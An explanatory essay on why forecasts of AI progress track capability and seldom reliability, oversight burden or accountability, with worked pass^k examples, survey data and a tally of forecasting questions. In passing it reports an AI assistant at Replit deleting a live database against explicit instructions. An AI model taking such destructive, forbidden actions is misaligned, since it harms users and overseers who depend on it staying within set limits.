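# Forecasting the trustworthiness of AI systems in deployment, not only their capability

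## What is the difference between a capable AI system and a trustworthy one?

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating how artificial intelligence will develop, usually with a date or a probability attached. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a typical question from the field, which is whether AI will be able to do a particular job within a certain number of years. An employer thinking of handing that job to AI would also ask how often the system will get it wrong, how many hours staff will spend checking its work, and who pays when a mistake gets through. A forecast of ability helps answer these questions only to the extent that ability and dependability are correlated, and people tend to blur the two in ordinary speech.

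### Capability, reliability, trustworthiness and trust

Capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions. Researchers usually measure it by the system's success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A home cook who has once made a perfect soufflé is capable of making one.

Reliability is how dependably a system does what it can do across repeated runs, in changed conditions and over time, and how predictable and limited its failures are. A cook is reliable if the soufflé also rises on a weeknight in someone else's oven, and if a failed one delays dinner but doesn't start a fire. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and treats all four as independent of raw capability. A modest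 system can therefore be very reliable within its limits, and a capable one can still fail badly. For example, the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on a system. Reliability is a large part of it but seldom all of it. A lift passenger doesn't know the lift's failure rate, but can reasonably step in because there is an alarm button and an inspector's certificate, and the owner is liable for accidents. European guidelines for trustworthy AI similarly list human oversight and accountability alongside technical robustness, as Ferrario and Hatherley recount in *Update Opacity* (2026). The paper also ties trustworthiness to a context of use and warns that an update can leave users relying on habits they formed with an earlier version. A system can therefore be trustworthy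 for sorting invoices but not for approving them, and its trustworthiness can become doubtful after an update.

Two of the lift's features need names. The first is oversight burden, the human time and attention spent checking, approving, correcting or rescuing a system, per unit of work done. A manager who rereads every letter a new clerk drafts has this burden. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reports a common complaint that people spend more effort monitoring autonomous machines because they are unsure what the machines will do. For AI agents, systems that take a series of actions with tools to complete a task, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the cost of a success has to include the failed attempts, the recovery and the review.

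Accountability is the set of arrangements that require a named party to report, explain, correct or pay for a failure. If a plumber's joint leaks, the plumber has to come back and fix it, and an insurer pays for the damaged ceiling. Shneiderman counts insurers among the independent structures that support trust, along with regulators, auditors and certifying bodies.

Trust, finally, is people's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not anything justifies it. One passenger sleeps soundly in a car with worn brakes and another grips the armrest of a well-maintained aeroplane. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013), in *What we don't understand about trust*, puts trustworthiness first: it is the thing people have to judge, and trust is their response to it. O'Neill has competent and honest friends whom she would not trust to post a letter, because they are forgetful. (Some philosophers keep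 the word for relationships in which betrayal is possible. One can rely on a desk to hold up a computer, in an example from the University of Nottingham, without trusting the desk. Surveys about AI generally use the looser sense.)

### Why surveys of trust measure something else

Polls about trust in AI measure public attitudes and are weak evidence about the systems themselves, because the answers vary so much with who is answering. Edelman (2025), a communications firm, polled about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025 and found that 87% trusted AI in China and 32% in the United States. Part of that gap could reflect different products. But product differences are a poor explanation for the gap within Britain, where 59% of people aged 18 to 34 trusted AI and only 18% of those aged 55 and over, because much the same systems were available to both groups. Trust also doesn't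 closely follow improvements in the systems. In the United States, it rose by two percentage points between November 2023 and October 2025, while the leading models improved greatly.

Measured trust also depends on how the survey question is worded. In the 2025 edition of the annual developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, even though the share using the tools or planning to had risen from 76% to 84% (ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026). A year later, Stack Overflow (2026) announced that 87% had some level of trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before. The tools had improved, but the answer options had also changed. The 87% includes the largest group, the 48% who chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", and another 16% who trusted AI for low-risk work only. Just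 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. A developer who distrusted the tools in 2025 and checked every line could have picked the 48% option in 2026 without changing their mind, so that answer is better read as a comment on oversight burden.

Larger samples do not solve this problem. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. Each respondent read a description of generative AI, healthcare AI, AI in hiring or AI in general, and then answered questions about it. This design suits comparisons of public attitudes, but answers about a category as broad as "healthcare AI" can't be checked against any system's failure record. Attitudes also don't reliably predict behavior. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, the survey found 46%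 willing to trust AI systems and 66% relying on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Researchers at King's College London describe a similar gap between the trust people report in surveys and the distrust they act on.

### Two agents that both score 80%

Benchmark scores measure the system, but an average success rate can hide most of what a user needs to know. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80 and fails the other 20, while Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task. Both have a success rate of 80%, and on a single run A scores exactly 80 while B usually scores within eight points of that. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes related work for often reporting only the first-attempt success rate, too often from a single run.

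Repeated attempts separate the two agents. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is pass@k, which *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used for programs that either pass their tests or fail them. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced that measure as pass^k, on the ground that such work requires consistency. With five attempts per task:

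| | One attempt | All five succeed (pass^5) | At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 33% | 99.97% |

The calculation has to be done for each task and the results then averaged, as in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026). A always succeeds on 80 of its tasks and always fails on the other 20, so the correct result is 80%. Raising its overall 80% to the fifth power would wrongly give 33%.

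In practice, testers don't know p and must estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in eight runs out of ten, there are 252 ways to pick five of those runs, and 56 of the picks contain only successes. *τ-bench* uses that share, 22%, as its estimate of the chance that the agent succeeds five times out of five. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, but that method overstates consistency on average, because it raises the estimate more after a lucky result than it lowers it after an unlucky one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that when every run succeeds, the estimated error falls to zero, even though the true success rate may be below 100%. Agent B will succeed five times out of five on about a third of its tasks, and on those tasks the results don't distinguish it from A.

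For someone dividing up work, the difference is large. Suppose each of the 100 tasks takes a person an hour by hand. Once they know which 20 tasks A fails, they can do those themselves and leave the rest to A without checking, which takes 20 hours. They can't predict which tasks B will fail, so they have to check every output. B needs 1.25 attempts per task on average, which means about 125 checks. At ten minutes each, the checks take 21 hours, about the same as with A. If an automatic test can do the checking, B finishes all 100 tasks with no human work and is clearly the better agent. If each check takes half an hour, using B takes more than 62 hours of the person's time. If checking an answer means redoing the task, it takes 125 hours, compared with 100 hours for doing all the tasks by hand.

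These calculations assume that checks catch every error and that failed attempts do no damage, which are strong assumptions for an agent that can delete a database. They also assume that A's user has the list. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates why this last assumption matters with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. Road bends largely predict the performance of one system and fog that of another, so a passenger could check the route or the weather before deciding whether to go. Two of the six follow no simple pattern, so their passengers have no similar way to decide.

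Real models are mixtures of A and B. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four close variants, and tested 18 models on them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they got all four variants right on all four tries for an average of 85.8% of families. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, as A does, and half from questions that it sometimes got right, as B does. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants, so a user would find it hard to predict even the consistent failures. The scores probably understate how well the models handle everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development.

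### What counts as a forecast

A forecast, in the sense used by people who keep score, has several parts: a question, a date by which the answer will be known, and a probability, or a spread of probabilities when the answer is a number. It also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how the question comes out, and a scoring rule that turns the forecast and the outcome into a grade. Reliability can be the subject as easily as capability. One could ask whether any model will get at least 98% of the families in *Humanity's First Exam* entirely right by 31 December 2027, where the best in the original test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4%. The criteria would name the public leaderboard as the source of the answer and provide for its disappearance. (What else makes such a question a good one is a subject in itself.)

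The most common scoring rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of yes scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the answer is yes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is no. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For someone who believes 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. Over many questions, scores of this kind favour calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For a calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen.

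A common criticism of AI forecasting is that it predicts capability and omits reliability, oversight burden and accountability. The record of questions forecasters have asked could refute this criticism or show that it is only partly true. Forecasters may have asked about failures in one industry but not in others, or built a reliability threshold into a capability question, as when they predict the length of task that an agent will complete 80% of the time. The omission might also be harmless, if reliability rises so regularly with capability that one forecast serves for both. *Humanity's First Exam* gives that possibility some support, because its 18 models rank in nearly the same order on single tries as on the strict test of consistency. But the gap between two models can be much larger on the consistency test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra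 on single tries and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

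## What have technology forecasts asked about?

Forecasters have mostly asked when a technology will become possible, how well it will score on a test and, more recently, how many people will use it. They have seldom asked how often it will fail, and even less often how much human checking it will need or who will be responsible for its mistakes. A few of the exceptions come close to measuring reliability, and forecasts of serious harm from AI have become more common.

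### Expert panels and researcher surveys

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation published *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. Their panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population growth, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. For many developments, the experts estimated the year by which each had a 50 percent chance of having happened. A panel could get that year right without considering how well the technology would work.

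Later reviews of forecast accuracy also looked at whether and when technologies arrived. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely before the end of the century. Judges rated fewer than half of them as good forecasts that came true in time. For computers and communication, the share was about 80%.

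Surveys of AI researchers adopted this kind of question and defined its terms explicitly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports what 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues predicted in October 2023. The survey asked when AI could feasibly do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment processing site from scratch. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. A task can therefore be feasible before anyone has built a system that does it, so there may be no system whose failure rate could be forecast. Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

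The survey's broadest question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." This definition indirectly covers reliability and oversight, since "better" presumably means making fewer serious mistakes and an unaided machine has no one checking its work. But it describes only an end point, so forecasts of it are little use to a hospital that wants to know how much help machines will need in three years.

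The combined forecast gave that end point a 50% chance by 2047. A separate group of respondents answered a very similar question about the full automation of labor, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of about 70 years is hard to defend. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but it may be a framing effect, a difference produced by the wording. Other possible causes they mention are that only people answering the question about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that only the question about occupations came after a series of questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver.

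A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, while others gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. The date from both groups combined was 13 years closer than in the 2022 survey, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. This shift is reasonable evidence that in 2023 researchers came to expect faster progress, but the dates themselves deserve little weight.

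### Contests on benchmark scores

Benchmark forecasts are easier to grade, because they concern a published number on a date only a year or so away. In August 2021 a machine learning group at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH is a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognize actions in short videos. Only the fourth, Adversarial CIFAR-10, is about robustness, a part of reliability. It tests whether a system can still classify small pictures after an attacker has altered them slightly to fool it.

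| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results fell far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. The overconfidence was partly due to Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions. But the MATH result would also have surprised a group of forecasters with a strong record who worked without that limit. They had put only about a 25% chance on scores above 50.3% by 2026, four years later.

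Only the robustness benchmark fell short of its forecast. One benchmark is weak evidence that reliability improves more slowly than people expect while capability improves faster. The shortfall was under four points, and forecasters had not considered such a result nearly impossible. Benchmark records also jump when somebody publishes a better system, so a forecast's accuracy can depend on the timing of one paper. The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day of the deadline, and a day's delay would have made that forecast look far better. Similarly, one strong paper on adversarial CIFAR-10 could have closed the robustness gap. Resisting deliberate tampering with small pictures is also very different from doing the same office task correctly fifty times. Finally, a shortfall depends on how optimistic the forecasters were, so it can't show by itself that progress was slow.

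In the 2023 round, the best score on MATH rose to 69.6%, within the range that Hypermind's forecasters expected by then. They were far off on MMLU again. Their median forecast in the summer of 2022 was about 72.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86.4% the following spring. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, did better on MMLU. In 2021, forecasters had expected the best MATH score to be just over 50% by June 2025, so the 2023 result showed two years early that this forecast was too low. The organizers' review of the 2023 round covered only MATH and MMLU, which they considered the most notable benchmarks, so it did not follow up on the robustness result.

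The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 combined benchmark forecasts with questions about catastrophe. Specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments) made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other global risks, then tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. In the opening stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 55%, so they thought a higher score very unlikely. A Google model had reached 50% in the summer of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later found that both groups had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). The tournament was not designed to cover the wide range of ordinary failures between benchmark scores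 and global disasters, such as a wrong invoice or a deleted file.

More recent forecasters have done better on benchmarks. In the AI 2025 survey, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed the results with the organizers. The respondents were not typical, since half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts on the numerical questions were as follows.

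| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
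| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and their errors on the other benchmarks went in both directions. They did worse on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half, and on public concern, which they overestimated. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that starting from the right figure and assuming revenue would triple would still have given only about $19 billion. Skill at forecasting benchmarks may therefore not carry over to real-world measurements, which have to provide most of the evidence on reliability and oversight burden.

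Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for persuasion and for model autonomy. The levels described what a model could help someone do, so these questions were about capability. A model reached the "high" level for weapons, for example, if it gave meaningful help to a person with basic training in a relevant field. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance of happening in 2025, and it happened. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April, which left that question without an answer. The survey ran again in 2026.

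### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest continuing exercise is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Each month, experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer five or six questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves, with 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. It sorts the questions into inputs, capabilities, adoption, impacts and scenarios. Reliability has no category of its own, though a question about failure rates could fit under capabilities or impacts.

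LEAP covers the use of AI much more than the earlier exercises did. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from an estimated 4.1% in late 2024, and that 15% of adults would use AI for companionship every day, up from 6%. Experts also forecast the share of ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide. These forecasts are useful, but they are poor measures of trustworthiness. An hour spent correcting a chatbot's report may well count as an hour of AI assistance, so assisted hours could rise because the tools had become more useful or because people were spending longer correcting their mistakes.

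One early result on capability resembles the MATH result in the Hypermind contest. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of those problems soon after the survey closed.

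LEAP does cover reliability, usually as part of a question about something else. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asks what share of panelists will choose each description as the best match. In these scenarios, a capability counts as achieved only if a system has it "reliably", which typically means at least as reliably as professionals who do the work. This is a stricter standard than feasibility in the researcher survey, where a lab only had to be able to build the system within a year.

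The same scenarios contain a rough measure of oversight burden. Under slow progress, an AI-written novel still needs heavy rewriting by a person, and household robots need occasional guidance. Under moderate progress, the novel needs only the editing a publisher would normally do, and the robots need no guidance. But each panelist has to choose one scenario as a whole, including its predictions about songs, vacations, factories and cars. If most panelists choose "moderate" in 2030, their choice will not show whether the amount of human help went down. Forecasters could have given separate estimates for the hours of editing or the number of times a person has to rescue a robot.

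Two other questions address reliability directly, but they ask experts to forecast panelists' opinions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report, the median expert expected 35% of panelists to agree in 2030 that hallucination, the production of plausible but false information, is a serious limitation of the best AI systems. In the third wave, the median expert expected 40% of panelists to say that unreliability had significantly slowed adoption. Of nine possible barriers, only the difficulty of integrating AI into organizations scored as high. Murphy and colleagues report wide disagreement about unreliability, with the middle half of the experts giving answers from 20% to 60%.

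In their written reasons, some forecasters on the panel expected search tools and automatic checkers to reduce false statements until few people considered them serious. Others expected errors to remain a constraint in medicine and law, where mistakes have worse consequences. These views are compatible, since the overall error rate could fall a great deal and still be too high for a hospital. If the panel had instead forecast the error rate in particular uses, the answers would show how much of the disagreement is about the technology and how much is about the meaning of "serious".

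### A count of the questions

A rough count shows how rare questions about reliability, oversight and accountability have been. No forecasting exercise supplied the figures below. They are an original count, which puts each question in one category according to the quantity that decides the answer:

- Capability: what a system can do, or what it scores.
- Adoption: how much people use AI or spend on it.
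- Reliability: failure rates, consistency, or performance under changed conditions.
- Oversight: the amount of human checking, correction or rescue.
- Accountability: who must report, explain, correct or pay for failures.
- Harm: deaths or losses.
- Other: everything else, including investment, electricity, employment and politics.

A question with several dates counts once, and open-ended questions that ask for no number do not count.

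| Exercise | Capability | Adoption | Reliability | Oversight | Accountability | Harm | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 researcher survey, dated milestones | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypermind contest | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI 2025 survey | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LEAP waves 1–3 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| LEAP waves 4, 8 and 9, as announced | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
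| Total (95 questions) | 67 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 |

About 70% of the questions concern capability, but the share falls to 44% (22 of 50) without the researcher survey, which covers 39 tasks, four occupations and two broad milestones. LEAP's first three waves had more questions on adoption than on capability, so the criticism that AI forecasting is only about capability is out of date. The narrower criticism that it neglects trustworthiness holds up better, since only one question is about reliability (Hypermind's, on altered pictures) and none is mainly about oversight or accountability.

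Some of these decisions could reasonably go the other way. OpenAI's risk levels count as capability here because they depended on what a model could do. Counting them as harm instead would raise harm from four to eight. Including every question that mentions reliability or sets a high success rate, such as the LEAP scenarios and the two questions about panelists' opinions, could raise reliability from one to about six. The count also omits LEAP's fifth to seventh waves, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and the researcher survey's questions about the consequences of AI. The last two would add to harm. One question in LEAP's fifth wave asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

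### Forecasts that set a higher bar

The 2023 researcher survey included a question about whether AI systems can be trusted to explain their own decisions. An honest explanation would make a system easier to check and its failures easier to trace. But a system can explain itself truthfully and still often be wrong, so the answers can only supplement an error rate.

Forecasts of time horizons come closer to addressing reliability. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human would need, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a stated probability. The evaluation group METR publishes horizons for software tasks at 50% and at the stricter 80%. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, drew on 80% horizons in its timeline. LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked when an agent would have an 80% horizon of at least eight hours. The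 Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

The panel also predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Performance at the stricter pass mark can evidently rise quickly too.

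An agent working at its 80% horizon fails one task in five, a rate few employers would accept from an accountant. Like any average success rate, the 80% figure does not show whether the same tasks fail every time. It also does not show whether a failed attempt wasted ten minutes or erased a database. For these reasons it is counted above as a capability question, although a 99% horizon with a record of the damage caused by failures would be a strong candidate for the reliability column.

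### Forecasts of harm

In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The medians were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

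If such an event happens at all, experts gave even odds that it will come by 2035 and one chance in four that it will come by 2031. Multiplying these figures by the 62% gives an overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 15% by 2031. (Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other.)

Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) resolved to "no" at the end of 2024. Metaculus users were far more pessimistic than LEAP's forecasters about a larger disaster. They gave a 40% probability to an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. Almost any such event would also meet LEAP's conditions, so its probability should be lower than LEAP's 15%, but the Metaculus forecast is more than twice that. The two groups may have had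 different ideas of what it means for AI to cause an event, or they may simply disagree, but in either case neither number is precise enough to set an insurance premium.

Even a perfect forecast of such events would be an incomplete guide to reliability, because the number of disasters depends on how much people use AI as well as how often it fails. If use grows tenfold while the rate of serious failure halves, the expected number of disasters rises fivefold, although each use is safer. LEAP's question also counts attacks in which the AI did what a criminal wanted. Infrastructure errors are the part of the question most relevant to reliability, and a forecast of only those errors, per year of operation, would be more useful to anyone running a power grid.

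The wave's other harm questions are broader still. Assuming rapid AI progress, experts gave a 5% chance that by 2050 an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, compared with 1% assuming slow progress. They also predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $70 billion in 2031 with rapid AI progress and $46 billion with slow progress. The cybercrime figure has a yearly official source, but it includes crimes unrelated to AI, so the difference between the two scenarios is more relevant here than either total.

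One question in the same wave touches on accountability. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released. Blocking a release can prevent failures, but it doesn't determine who has to explain or pay for those that happen.

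A recent Delphi study asked 272 experts about responsibility more directly. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The study's announcement, *New paper*, adds that they saw the developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern it as most responsible for reducing the risks, and users and other affected people as most vulnerable. In assigning responsibility, the experts were judging who ought to act. A forecast of accountability would predict what those parties will do, such as how many serious failures developers will report in a given year or what share of the people harmed will receive compensation.

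## Why do forecasters leave reliability out?

Only one of the 95 forecasting questions counted above concerns reliability, and forecasters have published very little about why. Six explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once. They have different remedies: if forecasters lack data, somebody can publish it, but more data won't help if they believe that reliability improves on its own.

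### What question writers say

Sempere (2023), a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, complained in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense* that AI questions rarely serve a particular decision. For example, the first few questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress concerned the number of papers on language processing, the software industry's share of the American economy and the price of computing power. Sempere suggested asking whether particular lines of safety research will succeed, but conceded that this might make a worse forecasting question. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes the same problem as a trade-off between rigor and relevance, and recommends asking some questions of each kind. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, separates questions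 fit for a tournament from those that would take too much effort to settle, but calls the boundary "fairly arbitrary".

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) had specialists rate the importance of research questions from 1 to 5. The panel gave 4.54 to how forecasts can inform decision makers, but only 3.42 to whether forecasters should focus on the capabilities or the impact of AI systems. The average for all questions was 3.83. Eight or nine people rated each of these two questions, so the scores are rough, and the low score could mean that the raters thought the answer was obviously "both".

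Direct testimony about reliability is even scarcer, so most of the evidence for the six explanations has to come from the questions that forecasters did ask.

### Definitions that stop short of deployment

The 2023 researcher survey told respondents to think about feasibility, deliberately leaving out deployment. This was done with good reason, because the date when hospitals start using an AI system depends on law, prices and staffing as well as on the technology, and machine learning researchers are experts only on the technology. But many failures appear only in use, so a definition that covers only what a system can do in the laboratory excludes them too.

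This explanation fits the researcher survey well but LEAP badly. LEAP's first three waves did cover deployment, with seven questions on adoption, but they had no questions on reliability, such as how often deployed systems fail.

Survey designers could also put an error limit in a feasibility question, such as when a robot will be able to fold laundry in a laboratory while damaging fewer than one garment in 10,000. If they would include this question, they objected only to asking about deployment, but if they would still prefer to leave out the limit, the definition was not the main obstacle.

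### Questions need a public score

A forecasting question is easiest to settle when somebody will publish the answer. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that forecasters avoid ambiguity by defining milestones as narrow skills, such as passing exams. Their example is a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95% chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the definition is too weak to reveal much about AI's effects. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a 2026 essay, calls this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys where the light is best. Researchers build benchmarks from isolated tasks with easily checked answers, and other people then treat the scores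 as a guide to everything else.

LEAP's use of time horizons supports this explanation. LEAP asked about the 80% horizon that METR publishes, but none of the LEAP questions in the count concerns a 99% horizon, which METR does not publish.

Missing data can't be the entire explanation, however. *τ-bench* introduced its measure of consistency in 2024, and no exercise in the count used it. Sempere's article also contains a list of data that would help AI forecasters. It includes computing prices, the size of models, company valuations, capability benchmarks and mentions of AI in political speeches, but no failure rates. Someone who badly wanted failure rates and couldn't find them would probably have listed them. (The list gave only examples, and it dates from 2023, when few companies were using agents.)

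*AI's Reliability Gap* reports a surge of new benchmarks related to reliability in 2026, so the next few rounds of forecasting should help show whether forecasters left reliability out because they lacked data. If they keep choosing mathematics problems when they could use the new scores, a lack of data probably wasn't the reason.

### What developers choose to publish

A company chooses which results to include when it announces a model. It has reason to publish a record score on a hard benchmark, which attracts customers and investors, and to leave out a failure rate that competitors could quote. Forecasters who take their questions from these announcements will therefore see many of the models' best results and few of their failure rates.

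The evidence about developers' motives is thin. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sorted 283 AI failures from 2012 to 2021 by cause, including overstated and misrepresented capabilities. Some vendors clearly exaggerate, but a collection of failures can't show how many do.

Poor testing can have the same effect without any concealment, because a company can publish every test result and still mislead its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by Epic, a hospital software company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions partly reflected what doctors already knew.

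A developer with an unusually dependable product also has a commercial reason to publish its failure rate, and buyers might then grow suspicious of rivals that don't. This pressure is weak unless companies measure failure the same way, because otherwise each can pick a flattering measure. Developers do sometimes publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic surveyed 81,000 people and reported that unreliability was their most common worry about AI, according to *AI's Reliability Gap*, but that finding doesn't show how often AI systems fail.

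Public records of failure don't seem to be enough to make forecasters ask about it. The law makes companies report failures of self-driving cars, yet LEAP's question about these cars concerned their share of ride-hailing trips. That is only one question, but it suggests that developers' silence isn't the main obstacle.

### Reliability as a by-product of capability

A forecaster who thinks better models will fail less often, by a predictable amount, doesn't need a separate forecast of reliability. People seldom give this as a reason for leaving out a question about reliability, but some hold similar views. For example, some LEAP panelists expected search tools and automatic checkers to make false statements rare.

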